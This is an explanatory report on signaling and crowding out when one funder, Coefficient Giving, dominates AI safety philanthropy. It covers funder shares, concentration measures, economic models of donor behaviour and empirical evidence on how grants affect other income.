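# Signaling and crowding out when one large funder dominates a research field

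## Who funds a research field, and when one funder dominates it

Private donors pay for much of the research in some young fields. In a few of these, including AI safety (the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm), one donor gives more than all the others combined. A grant from such a donor pays for work and also gives other donors information.

A research group needs $1 million for next year and gets $600,000 from the largest funder in its field. Other donors hear about the grant. They know that the funder's staff read the group's plans and questioned its researchers, which they haven't done themselves, so some of them conclude that the group must be good and add money of their own. Others notice that the group now needs only $400,000 and give elsewhere. A few may wonder why the funder stopped at $600,000. Economists speak of crowding out when one funder's grant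 causes others to give less, and of crowding in when it causes them to give more. They call an action a signal if others infer from it something that the actor knows and they do not. The same $600,000 from an unknown donor would cover as much of the budget but be a much weaker signal.

### How a grant comes about

A foundation is a legal body that holds a donor's money and gives it away. Some foundations employ their own staff to choose grants. Others rely on an adviser, an organization that investigates possible grants and may serve several donors. Either way, a program officer, also called a grantmaker, usually chooses the grants.

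Program officers do much of their work before anyone applies. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, grantmakers look for founders at conferences, publish calls for proposals, and sometimes think up a project and then search for someone to run it. In AI safety they seldom have a cost-effectiveness estimate, so they rely on rules of thumb, conversations with colleagues and the record of similar grants. Outside donors can't easily check these judgments, which is one reason they treat a grant itself as a sign of quality. Few people are in a position to make such judgments. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that the world had perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers.

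The program officer also decides what the money is for. A grantee may spend general support on anything it does, while a project grant covers one piece of work. A funder can also promise more money if the grantee reaches certain milestones. When the grant nears its end, the grantee may seek a renewal. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was called until November 2025, investigated renewals much as it did original grants, but looked more closely at what the grantee had done since. Renewals matter a great deal to a group that gets most of its income from one funder, because people can lose their jobs if the funder refuses.

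An organization's room for more funding is the additional money it could use well, so the amount depends on how cost-effective a use must be to count. GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, gives an example with three opportunities: $5 million for malaria medication in Chad and $5 million for the same in Burkina Faso, each eight times as cost-effective as handing out cash, and $20 million for cash transfers in Nigeria. If the bar is eight times as cost-effective as cash, only $10 million of the $30 million counts as room for more funding. A related figure, the funding gap, also depends on other donors. GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019) defines it as what a charity can use effectively minus what GiveWell expects its regular donors to give. A large grant from a regular donor therefore shrinks the gap that other donors see.

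### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and Cari Tuna started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Tuna recalled in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that most people told them to give to whatever they felt passionate about, and that this advice did not get them far. They set up a research project with GiveWell instead of hiring staff. The project became Open Philanthropy, which made its first AI safety grants in 2015. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025.

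Good Ventures still has no employees. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the organization as "outsourced foundation staff". The people who investigate grants work for Coefficient Giving LLC, which makes no grants itself. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the bodies that do, including the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor recommends gifts) and a public charity. Tuna chairs the company's board, and Moskovitz sits on it along with the chief executive, Alexander Berger, and GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld. An outside body formally approves each grant that the staff recommend, but Coefficient Giving reports that nearly every grant that reaches this stage is approved.

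Very few people can decide whether Coefficient Giving makes a grant. Its *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes rules that let up to 10% of a program officer's grantmaking go ahead, subject to some basic checks, even if senior staff could not easily imagine coming to support it. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. An outside donor who is encouraged by a Coefficient grant may therefore be relying on the opinion of two people.

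For most purposes, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures can be treated as one funder. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). But Good Ventures sometimes declines to make a grant that Coefficient Giving likes, and Coefficient Giving then looks for another donor. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions some conservative groups working on AI policy as an example. Moskovitz also gives on other people's advice, as the figures for 2026 show.

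### The funders of AI safety

80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the fullest list of current funders. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, is itself a small funder, and its figures, as of November 1, 2026, are partly best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
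|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
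| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Longview mainly advises rich donors, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, is the only real newcomer among the biggest names. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* remarked that the others had all been in the field for a long time.

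Coefficient Giving's growth accounts for much of the change between the columns. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than the $351 million it committed to the same work in all of 2025.

### Measuring dominance

The simplest measure of dominance is a funder's share of the field's funding. Coefficient Giving's share was 72% (409/566) in 2025 and is expected to fall to 54% (1,000/1,852) in 2026.

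A share describes one funder and ignores how the rest of the money divides. Economists who study markets often use the sum of squared shares instead (the Herfindahl–Hirschman index):

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

where each *s* is one funder's share. With a single funder, *H* is 1. With *n* funders of equal size it is 1/*n*. It has a handy interpretation: pick two of the field's dollars at random, and *H* is the chance that they came from the same funder. For AI safety *H* comes to 0.54 in 2025 and 0.33 in 2026, so the field has gone from the equivalent of fewer than two equal funders to the equivalent of three. Coefficient Giving's own share, squared, makes up nearly all of both figures.

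Grantees most want to know whether anyone else would step in if their main funder left, and neither number shows this. It depends on how much the grantee needs and whether another funder has that much uncommitted money, wants to fund that kind of work, and can decide in time. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving, which is more than the $157 million that all the other funders in the table together gave in 2025. Redwood Research, a technical lab, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and half of that is about what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees in 2025. A lab in Redwood's position also couldn't simply apply elsewhere, because the four next-largest funders on the 2026 figures take no general applications. A researcher who needs $50,000 is much better off, because half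 a dozen of the smaller funders accept general applications and some of them answer within days or weeks.

These measures can point in opposite directions. If one funder gives half of a field's money and a single rival gives the other half, *H* is 0.50. If fifty donors who each give 1% replace the rival, the large funder's share stays the same but *H* drops to about 0.26, so the field looks half as concentrated. Yet a grantee that loses the large funder is worse off than before, because there is no longer a second large funder to turn to.

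In practice too, the largest funder is not always the hardest to replace. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 through 2028. But their share of GiveWell's own operating expenses is capped at 20%, so GiveWell could lose them and keep its staff. A small funder can be the one that nobody replaces. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants before 2025, and has said it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making some.

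In this report, a "dominant funder" is one so large in a field that no other could replace it as the main supporter of most grantees, because replaceability is what matters for crowding out and signaling. Coefficient Giving met this definition in 2025, when the next-largest funder gave about a seventh as much, and it probably still does. The other funders expect to give $852 million combined in 2026, but none expects to give more than a quarter of Coefficient Giving's total, and they have their own grantees to support. Weighted by dollars, most of the field has no alternative main supporter, but it is less clear that this is true of most grantees if every small project is counted.

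### How far to trust the figures

The $409 million for 2025 combines two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, with $324 million from its fund for transformative AI and $85 million from a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risk generally. If none of the grants on the second list were for AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share would be 67% instead of 72%. The public lists also omit some grants, including the Resolution and Redwood grants, which probably lowers the calculated share. There is no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If it had given all of that in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would still be 69%.

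The 2026 figures are less certain. Coefficient Giving's September post lists "over $1 billion" for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and counts more than $150 million of biosecurity grants separately, which suggests that the $1 billion is for AI alone. Manifund describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks, which would include biosecurity as well as AI. In that case, the AI share would be closer to half. The amounts in the post are also commitments, some of which run for two or three years, so the grantees won't spend the whole billion in 2026.

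Changing the estimates for other funders affects the result about as much. In July the bulletin's compiler doubled a half-year rise in Longview's running total, which implied about $350 million for 2026. The November table lists $200 million. With the July figure, Coefficient Giving's share would be 50% and *H* would be 0.30. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also an estimate. The foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants by November 1, and its program also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effect on young people. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's share rises to 62% and *H* to 0.42.

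Some money is also listed under a funder other than its source, or counted twice. Of the $63.1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round recommended in 2026, $29.0 million is Moskovitz's. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and now makes grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and any of that money it grants to others could be counted again. Moskovitz's $29.0 million belongs with Good Ventures if the concern is that one fortune might stop funding the field, but with the Survival and Flourishing Fund if the concern is that one set of people judges every project, because the fund's own recommenders chose the grants.

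The largest omission is spending by companies and governments. Manifund keeps a few such items outside its table, including computing worth $250 million that the chipmaker NVIDIA promised to UK research over five years, but at $50 million a year this would barely change the totals. The bulletin has no figure for the safety teams that AI companies and government institutes employ. Those teams would have to cost about $660 million a year to bring Coefficient Giving's 2025 share of all safety spending down to a third, and they may well cost that much. But an independent nonprofit can't apply for the money a company spends on its own staff, so counting that money would change the picture of who pays for safety research much more than it would change any grantee's dependence on Coefficient Giving.

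Measuring funders' shares also assumes that funders are independent, and these may not be. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI stock. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends heavily on AI. The next wave of donors would get their money from AI companies too. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and staff of the AI company Anthropic could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once OpenAI and Anthropic are public. Coefficient Giving's share could shrink quickly if those donors arrive. But if AI companies lost most of their value, the funders best placed to replace one another could all run short of money at once.

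## Why a large grant can reduce what other donors give

The other funders of AI safety might have given more in 2025 if Coefficient Giving had given less. Economists have a standard model of how donors respond to each other's gifts, which they developed mainly to study government grants. In its simplest form, it predicts that other donors will cut back until a grant adds almost nothing to total funding. Real donors mostly don't cut back that much, and knowing why makes it easier to guess which donors a large grant will drive away.

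### Two donors and one project

Economists call something a public good if one person can benefit from it without leaving less for others and nobody can exclude people who didn't pay. Published safety research is a fairly good example. Charities fit the model even when they hand out ordinary things such as meals. Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, points out that donors who care about the recipients all benefit from each meal, whoever bought it. So every donor has a reason to free-ride by letting somebody else pay.

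Suppose that two donors have 12 each (thousands of dollars, say). Each keeps some of it, gives the rest to a project, and values the result at

√(own consumption) + √(total given)

Because of the square roots, each extra unit is worth less than the one before, both in the donor's pocket and in the project. A donor gives until one more unit would be worth the same in either place, and here that happens when the donor's own consumption equals the total given, *G*. So each donor keeps *G* and gives 12 − *G*. The two gifts have to add up to the total:

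*G* = 2(12 − *G*), so *G* = 8

Each donor gives 4 and keeps 8. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither donor can do better by changing only their own gift. If both gave 8, each would value the result at 6 instead of about 5.7. But a donor who expects the other to give 8 does best by giving only 2, so neither would keep an agreement to give 8 unless something enforced it.

Now an outside funder grants the project 3. If each donor expected the other to go on giving 4, each would cut their own gift to 2.5. But then the total would be back at 8 and both donors would have more to spend than before, so they would each give a little more again. They settle at 3 each:

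*G* = 3 + 2(12 − *G*), so *G* = 9

The grant of 3 has raised the total by 1.

| Outside grant | Each donor gives | Total for the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 15 | 0 | 15 |

Once the grant reaches 12 units, both donors have stopped giving, so each further unit adds a full unit to the project. The first 12 units pay for only 4 units of extra work, while the next 12 pay for 12. A funder that already pays for nearly all of a group's work may therefore have crowded out a lot of giving in the past but crowd out very little with its next grant.

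Crowding out gets worse as the number of donors rises. With *n* donors like these two, each dollar of the grant adds only 1/(*n* + 1) of a dollar to the total as long as they keep giving. With ten donors, that is about 9 cents.

### The neutrality result

The grant of 3 raises the project's total funding because it leaves the two donors better off, and they spend part of the gain on the project. Suppose instead that a government taxes each donor 1.5 and grants the project the 3 it collects. Each donor now has 10.5 and gives 2.5, which leaves 8, the same as before the tax. The project gets 3 from the government and 5 from the donors, so the total is still 8.

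Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that this doesn't depend on the square roots, or on the donors having the same tastes. With only one private good, the proof goes like this:

1. Donor *i* has income *y*ᵢ, gives *g*ᵢ and consumes the rest. At the donor's best choice, the last dollar is worth the same consumed or given. This condition ties the donor's consumption to the total, so consumption is some function *f*ᵢ(*G*). In the example, *f*ᵢ(*G*) is just *G*.
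2. Each donor's budget is therefore *y*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*G*). Adding up the budgets of all the donors, with *Y* for their combined income, gives *Y* − *G* = *f*₁(*G*) + … + *f*ₙ(*G*).
3. Individual incomes have dropped out of this equation. Moving money from one donor to another leaves *Y* alone, so it leaves *G* alone too. If *G* stays the same then so does everyone's consumption, and each donor's gift must change by exactly as much as their income did.

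Crowding out by a tax-funded grant follows, since donors can treat the tax as a gift they have already made. The result needs four premises:

- Donors care about their own consumption and the total, but not about who gave it.
- Everyone whose income changes was already giving, and nobody loses more than they gave.
- The money for the grant comes from those same donors.
- There is only one public good.

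Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, extended Warr's result and worked out what happens when a transfer is too large for the result to hold. In the example, moving 4 from one donor to the other leaves the total unchanged, because the poorer donor stops giving and the richer one gives 8. If 5 moves instead, the poorer donor would like to take money back out of the project but can't. The richer donor, who now has 17, gives 8.5, and the total rises.

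Some laboratory evidence supports neutrality when experimenters set up the game to match the theory. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment in which researchers unexpectedly moved income between group members, and total giving by each group did not change. Individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts, but the gap was similar for those who lost money and those who gained it, so the two roughly cancelled.

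A philanthropic funder can't tax other donors to pay for its grants, as Coefficient Giving can't tax Jaan Tallinn. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) show in *Why Do People Give?* that for donors who care only about a project's total funding, a dollar from somebody else is as good as a dollar of extra income. If they would have given the project 50 cents of an extra dollar of income, they respond to a dollar of outside money by cutting their own gift by the 50 cents they would have kept.

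Most people would put far less than half of an extra dollar into a charity. *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) reports that US households give away nearly 2% of their income on average. A household that gave a charity 2 cents of each extra dollar, and cared only about the charity's total funding, would cut its gift by 98 cents for each dollar of a new grant until it was giving nothing. If real crowding out is much smaller than this, the main reason must be that donors care about something besides the total, not that philanthropists use their own money.

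The assumption that everybody gives is also a problem. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) say it is more plausible where people have similar means, which AI safety donors do not. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988), the economist James Andreoni showed that if donors care only about the total, the share of people who give anything falls toward zero as the population grows. Only the richest still give, according to *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019). On this theory, a dominant funder should be more or less alone, yet Manifund's list for AI safety includes a dozen other funders. Several are rich enough that they might give even in the model, but that hardly explains why the smallest ones give.

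### Donors who like to give

Andreoni proposed in 1989 that donors also get a warm glow, a satisfaction from giving apart from what the gift achieves. For these donors, somebody else's $100 gift is not a full substitute for their own. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, concluded that crowding out is therefore incomplete, even when taxes pay for the grant.

Warm glow makes a large difference in the two-donor example. Let each donor value the result at

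√(own consumption) + √(total given) + ½√(own gift)

Without a grant, each donor now gives about 7.1 and the total is 14.2. A grant of 12, which reduced both gifts to zero before, lowers each gift only to 6, and the total rises to 24. However large the grant becomes, neither donor gives less than 2.4, the amount each would give purely for the warm glow.

This version of the model also predicts that crowding out weakens as other people's gifts grow. Once a project has plenty of money, another dollar does little for it, so the donor's remaining reason to give is mostly the warm glow, which a grant can't replace. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested this prediction with the American Red Cross. They paired each participant with a child whose home had burned, and a foundation put up a fixed sum for books for that child. Only the participant could add to it. Crowding out was essentially complete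 when the foundation's sum was low, which on its own would suggest that people care only about the total, but it was incomplete when the sum was high.

Buying books for one child is very different from choosing between research groups, but the experiment isolates the motive. Earlier laboratory results are less consistent. Andreoni found incomplete crowding out in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, and so did most later experimenters, but Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues list estimates that range from zero to complete crowding out.

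Donors surely differ in how much warm glow they feel. Andreoni (2019) writes in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* that complete crowding out requires donors who judge a gift only by its consequences. A donor who gives according to funding gaps, such as those GiveWell calculates, is close to that description. Such donors should be the quickest to leave when a dominant funder arrives, and they are also the most likely to have compared the alternatives carefully. Someone who gives $500 a year to a lab because a friend works there will probably keep giving.

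### Projects that need a minimum amount

Many projects need a minimum amount of money before they can produce any research, whereas the argument so far has assumed that every dollar buys some. A new lab, for example, may need a lease, computing power and several salaries before it can do anything. In Andreoni's 1998 theory of such fixed costs, a large grant can raise what other people give.

Suppose the project needs at least 14 and achieves nothing with less. The two donors have 12 each and the same tastes as at the start, without the warm glow. If each expects the other to give 7, both give 7 and the project goes ahead. But if each expects the other to give nothing, neither gives, because neither can pay 14 alone. Both outcomes are equilibria, although both donors would prefer the first.

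An outside funder now promises 3, whatever the others do. This is a lead gift, a large gift that a funder makes and announces before other donors decide. Economists call it seed money if, as here, it doesn't depend on what the others give. The project needs 11 more, and either donor would now rather pay all of it than see the project fail. Nobody giving is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the donors contribute the remaining 11.

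The effect depends on the size of the grant. A promise of 1 would leave 13 to raise, which is still more than either donor has, so the project could remain unfunded. A grant of 14 would pay for everything, and the donors would give nothing. Even the grant of 3 reduces private giving if the donors were already going to pay for the project themselves, because they then give 3 less and no extra research is done. Fundraisers seem to have learned something like this from experience. Andreoni cites a rule of thumb that a campaign for a new building should collect about 30% of its goal from a handful of large donors before going public.

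The same grant from a dominant funder can therefore crowd in gifts at a new organization and crowd them out at an established one. Some projects are also too big for anyone else to fund. For example, Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution is very unlikely to have replaced gifts that would otherwise have paid for the organization.

A grant can attract other donors by helping a charity grow, even if the charity has no minimum amount it must raise. Heutel notes that if a charity's costs per unit fall as it expands, a grant lets each later donation pay for more. A grant's value as a signal doesn't depend on fixed costs.

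### Less money, or money for something else

A donor who stops supporting one group may still give to others. The two-donor model leaves this out because it has only one project. Real donors want different things, and some want several. In Andreoni's example, some donors prefer a disaster charity that mostly supplies food, and others prefer one that specializes in medical aid. A grant to the food charity gives a donor who cares only about medical aid no reason to give less.

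Donors who support more than one cause can spread the effect of a grant, though. Faias and colleagues describe a case with two public goods, A and B. Donor 1 gives to A, donor 3 gives to B, and donor 2 gives to both. If income moves from donor 1 to donor 3, donor 1 gives less to A and donor 3 gives more to B. Donor 2 then shifts money from B to A, and this one donor's change is enough to return both totals to where they started.

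The same shifting happens when a funder brings in new money. Suppose a donor divides 24 units of money between personal spending, two AI safety groups and a malaria charity, and the value the donor places on each is the square root of the money it receives. The donor is the only source of money for all four until a funder grants 4 units to group A, one of the AI safety groups.

| | Before the grant | After the grant |
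|---|---|---|
| Donor keeps | 6 | 7 |
| Donor gives to group A | 6 | 3 |
| Donor gives to group B | 6 | 7 |
| Donor gives to the malaria charity | 6 | 7 |

Group A's accounts show that the donor gave it 3 less after a grant of 4, so crowding out looks like 75%. Across AI safety, the donor gives 10 instead of 12, a fall equal to 50% of the grant. Across all causes, the donor gives 17 instead of 18, a fall equal to 25%. All three rates are correct, so anyone who quotes one should say whether it covers the group, the field or all causes.

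Of the 3 that group A lost, the donor kept 1, gave 1 to malaria, and moved 1 to group B. AI safety as a field therefore loses 2, since the money moved to group B stays in the field. The 1 given to malaria still does some good, but the 1 the donor kept funds no charitable work, at least for now.

The move to group B may even be an improvement, since the donor moved because another dollar would have done less at A than at B after the grant. Outside donors are also sometimes better placed than the dominant funder to find group B, particularly if B is small and new and the funder's few grantmakers haven't looked at it yet. For a funder that wants the field to grow, a fall in its grantees' other income is therefore worrying mainly if the donors have stopped giving to the field.

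Donors who move on may misjudge how much the first group still needs. If every donor assumes that somebody else will cover the rest of a lab's budget, they can all leave for good reasons and the lab will still be short of money. Group A also depends more on one funder now, because the donor who used to supply all of its income supplies only three sevenths. Andreoni and Payne warn that relying on a few major donors leaves a charity vulnerable, so the gain from spreading money around is partly offset by the worse position A would be in if the funder ever pulled out.

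Small donors can also crowd out the large funder. Heutel shows that a government which cares about total funding will cut its own grant when private gifts rise, one-for-one in the simplest case. A philanthropic funder can do the same. If somebody gives $10,000 to a group whose whole budget Coefficient Giving would otherwise have covered, Coefficient Giving can give the group $10,000 less and use the money elsewhere. Donors often call this displacement "funging", and funders have devised rules for sharing a budget partly to deal with it. A small donor who expects displacement is in effect giving to whatever the large funder would support next, which might not be AI safety, because Coefficient Giving also works on other causes.

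## What happens to a charity's other income after a large grant

Charities' accounts are a misleading guide to crowding out. On the whole, they don't show private gifts falling when a large grant arrives, but this doesn't mean that the grant has no effect on donors. Andreoni gives the example of a natural disaster, after which the government and private donors both send more money to the Red Cross. Grants and gifts rise together, even if the grants discourage some donors. Similarly, if an AI safety lab publishes an impressive result, Coefficient Giving and several other funders may all decide to give it more. The lab's accounts will then look like crowding in, even if the other funders never heard about Coefficient's grant.

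To isolate a grant's effect on a charity's other income, researchers look for grants that rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how much donors like the charity. They have mostly found these in public funding, so their results may not apply to foundation grants if donors and grantees respond to those differently.

### Charities that stop asking

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied the tax returns of 8,062 US social-service charities from 1985 to 2002. To get around the disaster problem, they used changes in the seniority of each state's members of Congress. Seniority affects how much federal money a state's charities get, but donors have little reason to give a food bank more or less because their representative has served another term. Suppose a change in seniority reduces grants to each charity in one state by $100, and gifts to each rise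 by $76 compared with charities elsewhere. The drop in grants is then the likely cause, and crowding out is 76%.

In the 2011 study, each extra dollar of grants was associated with 2.5 cents more in gifts before the correction and 76 cents less after it. Payne had earlier made a similar correction, which raised the estimated drop in gifts from about zero to 50 cents per dollar of grants. Neither corrected estimate is precise. Given the standard error in the 2011 study, any drop from about 18 cents to $1.34 is plausible, and adding environmental charities to the sample raises the estimate from 76 cents to $1.26.

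The reason for the fall is more surprising than its size. For each extra dollar in grants, charities spent 14 cents less on fundraising. Andreoni and Payne estimated separately, using changes in charities' debts and premises costs, that a dollar of fundraising brings in about $5.64. So the charities lost about 80 cents (0.141 × 5.64) by asking less, which is slightly more than the whole fall in gifts:

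total change (−0.76) = donors' own response (+0.04) + effect of less fundraising (−0.80)

A charity that receives a new $10,000 grant spends $1,410 less on fundraising and receives $7,570 less in gifts, which leaves it $3,840 better off. If charities had kept fundraising as before, gifts would have risen by about 4 cents per dollar of grant.

A charity may give up $5.64 to save a dollar because its managers can't keep the surplus for themselves, and many of them dislike fundraising. Andreoni writes that most charities set a goal for the year and more or less stop raising money once they reach it. Watchdogs also discourage heavy spending on fundraising. Charity Navigator, which rates US charities, gave its lowest rating on this measure to food banks that raised less than $5 per dollar spent.

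Donors may have responded so little because they didn't know about the grants, rather than because they were indifferent to them. De Wit and colleagues (2017) cite earlier research in which most donors did not know how much money governments gave to an organization. The 4-cent estimate also varies widely by sample, from a fall of 36 cents to a rise of 18 cents.

### Individuals, events and foundations

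Canadian charities report gifts from individuals separately from event income and money from other charities, mostly foundations. In *Crowding Oot*, Andreoni and Payne (2013) used up to 15 years of these records, with 12,202 social-welfare and community charities in the main sample. They again relied on the seniority of politicians and found that each extra dollar of government money cut private income by 83 to 98 cents.

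| Source of private income | Share of private income | Change per extra $1 of government money |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from individuals | 43% | −19 to −36 cents |
| Fundraising events | 30% | −27 to −55 cents |
| Foundations and other charities | 27% | −15 to −30 cents |

Andreoni and Payne conclude that grants encourage individuals to give, even though gifts from individuals fell. They estimate that the drop in fundraising should have reduced these gifts by about 60 cents per dollar of grants. The actual loss was 24 to 41 cents smaller, and they attribute the difference to donors responding positively to the grants. But this assumes that charities cut fundraising by 22 cents per dollar of grants, the largest of four estimates, the smallest of which is 2 cents. If the true cut was 10 cents, another of the four estimates, the same calculation gives a donor response between a fall of 9 cents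 and a rise of 8. The Canadian evidence that grants crowd in individual gifts is therefore weak.

Foundations are a better guide to AI safety, where much of the other money also comes from professional funders. Andreoni and Payne expected foundations to know more than individuals about a charity's quality and finances, so they would learn little from a government grant, which would mainly reduce what their own money could add. The results only partly support this. When foundation money fell by 30 cents, about 14 cents came from the foundations' own response and the rest from charities fundraising less. The lower estimate is a fall of 17 cents, nearly all of it explained by reduced fundraising. Foundations also supplied about a quarter of private income and accounted for between a sixth and a third of the loss, so they did not clearly cut their giving more readily than other donors.

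A foundation that stops funding one charity will probably give the money to another, because the foundation's donor has already set it aside for charity. Andreoni and Payne estimate that at most two thirds of the money a charity loses is also lost to the charitable sector as a whole.

### Winners and losers of a lottery grant

Another way to deal with the disaster problem is to compare charities that won a grant with charities that applied for the same money and failed. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) makes this comparison using 5,071 applications to a program that spent UK National Lottery money on projects costing at least £60,000. Assessors scored each application on seven criteria, but the committees that made the decisions didn't follow the scores strictly, so some charities won a grant while others with equal or better scores got nothing.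 Winners' and losers' incomes had followed similar trends before the decision, so any gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the grant.

The table shows how much the winners' total income rose, compared with the losers', for each £1 granted. A figure of £1.00 means the winners lost no other income on balance and the losers didn't replace the missing grant from elsewhere.

| Charities compared | Charity's yearly income | Within three years | Within five years |
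|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £10,000–£100,000 | £0.88 | £1.00 |
| All applicants | £100,000–£1 million | £0.93 | £1.64 |
| Overlapping scores at the same meeting | £10,000–£100,000 | £0.87 | £0.97 |
| Overlapping scores at the same meeting | £100,000–£1 million | £0.48 | £1.11 |
| Low-scoring winners, high-scoring losers | £10,000–£100,000 | £0.80 | £1.03 |
| Low-scoring winners, high-scoring losers | £100,000–£1 million | £0.78 | £1.50 |

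A grant raised smaller charities' income by about its own value. Medium-sized charities seem to have attracted a further 64p per pound granted, though a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if grants had no effect on other income. Among applicants whose scores overlapped at a single meeting, probably the fairest comparison, the extra falls to 11p and could easily be zero. In that group, other income fell at first and recovered only in the fourth and fifth years. Andreoni and colleagues call the evidence for crowding in suggestive but not conclusive.

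Still, these results are far from the 75% to 100% crowding out in North America. The most likely reason is that most lottery applicants wanted money for a distinct new activity, so they had no existing fundraising for it to cut back. Some of the losers may also have closed. In an analysis that adjusted for other differences between the charities, winners were about 27% less likely than losers to disappear from the records in any given period.

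### Why the averages disagree

Some studies of US tax returns find crowding out, but Heutel found that government grants crowd in private gifts, and more strongly at younger charities. This makes sense if donors know less about young charities and so learn more from a grant. The lottery study also found a somewhat larger benefit for charities less than ten years old, although a charity's size mattered more than its age.

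Literature reviews haven't settled whether government support crowds out private donations. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence of crowding out. In *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), de Wit and Bekkers combined earlier estimates, about two thirds of which were negative and one third positive. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced private gifts by 64 cents on average, while in other studies gifts rose by 6 cents.

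That 6 cents is close to the US study's 2.5 cents before any correction, so the disaster problem may well affect many of the estimates behind the 6 cents. The experiments avoid this problem, but they also tell people about the grant and normally have no fundraiser who could cut back. Their 64 cents looks similar to the 76 cents for US charities, but it comes from donors giving less, while the US figure comes from charities cutting back on fundraising.

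Bernard and Gazel (2025) point out in *In or out?* that none of the 50 non-experimental studies in the 2017 review explicitly describes donors who can see what others have given. They analyzed 926,515 contributions to 16,498 projects on Ulule, a French crowdfunding site that shows each project's running total. As the total grew, people made smaller contributions to projects that anyone could benefit from, such as journalism, and larger ones to local projects and physical products. Published safety research is much more like journalism. But Ulule's backers often get something in return, and a total made up of many small contributions is much weaker evidence of quality than a grant from a funder with expert staff.

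Differences in what donors know and in what the money pays for probably explain part of the disagreement, but no one has fully explained it. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking reviewed four theories and judged that none sufficiently explains the findings.

### Research grants and private gifts

A grant that experts have approved should matter more to donors who fund research than to donors who fund a food bank, because research is harder to judge. A donor can visit a food bank and see whether it feeds people.

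*Research Grants Crowding Out and Crowding In Donations to Higher Education* (Gannaway, Heutel and Price, 2023) examines every private gift to a large US public university from 1938 to 2012. Research grants from the federal National Science Foundation (NSF) raised the number of gifts and lowered their average size. Other federal research money had neither effect. If donors treat a grant as a sign of quality, it is unclear why only NSF grants had these effects, because other agencies also ask experts to review proposals. Perhaps alumni hear more about NSF grants.

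The average gift can fall even if no one gives less. Suppose 100 alumni each give $1,000, and a grant attracts 20 new donors who give $100 each. The average falls from $1,000 to $850, but the total rises from $100,000 to $102,000. If the original 100 also cut their gifts to $900, the university would have more donors than before but receive only $92,000. Gannaway and colleagues found that previous donors and new donors respond differently. For a research group that depends on a few large donors, how those donors respond matters far more than how many new ones arrive.

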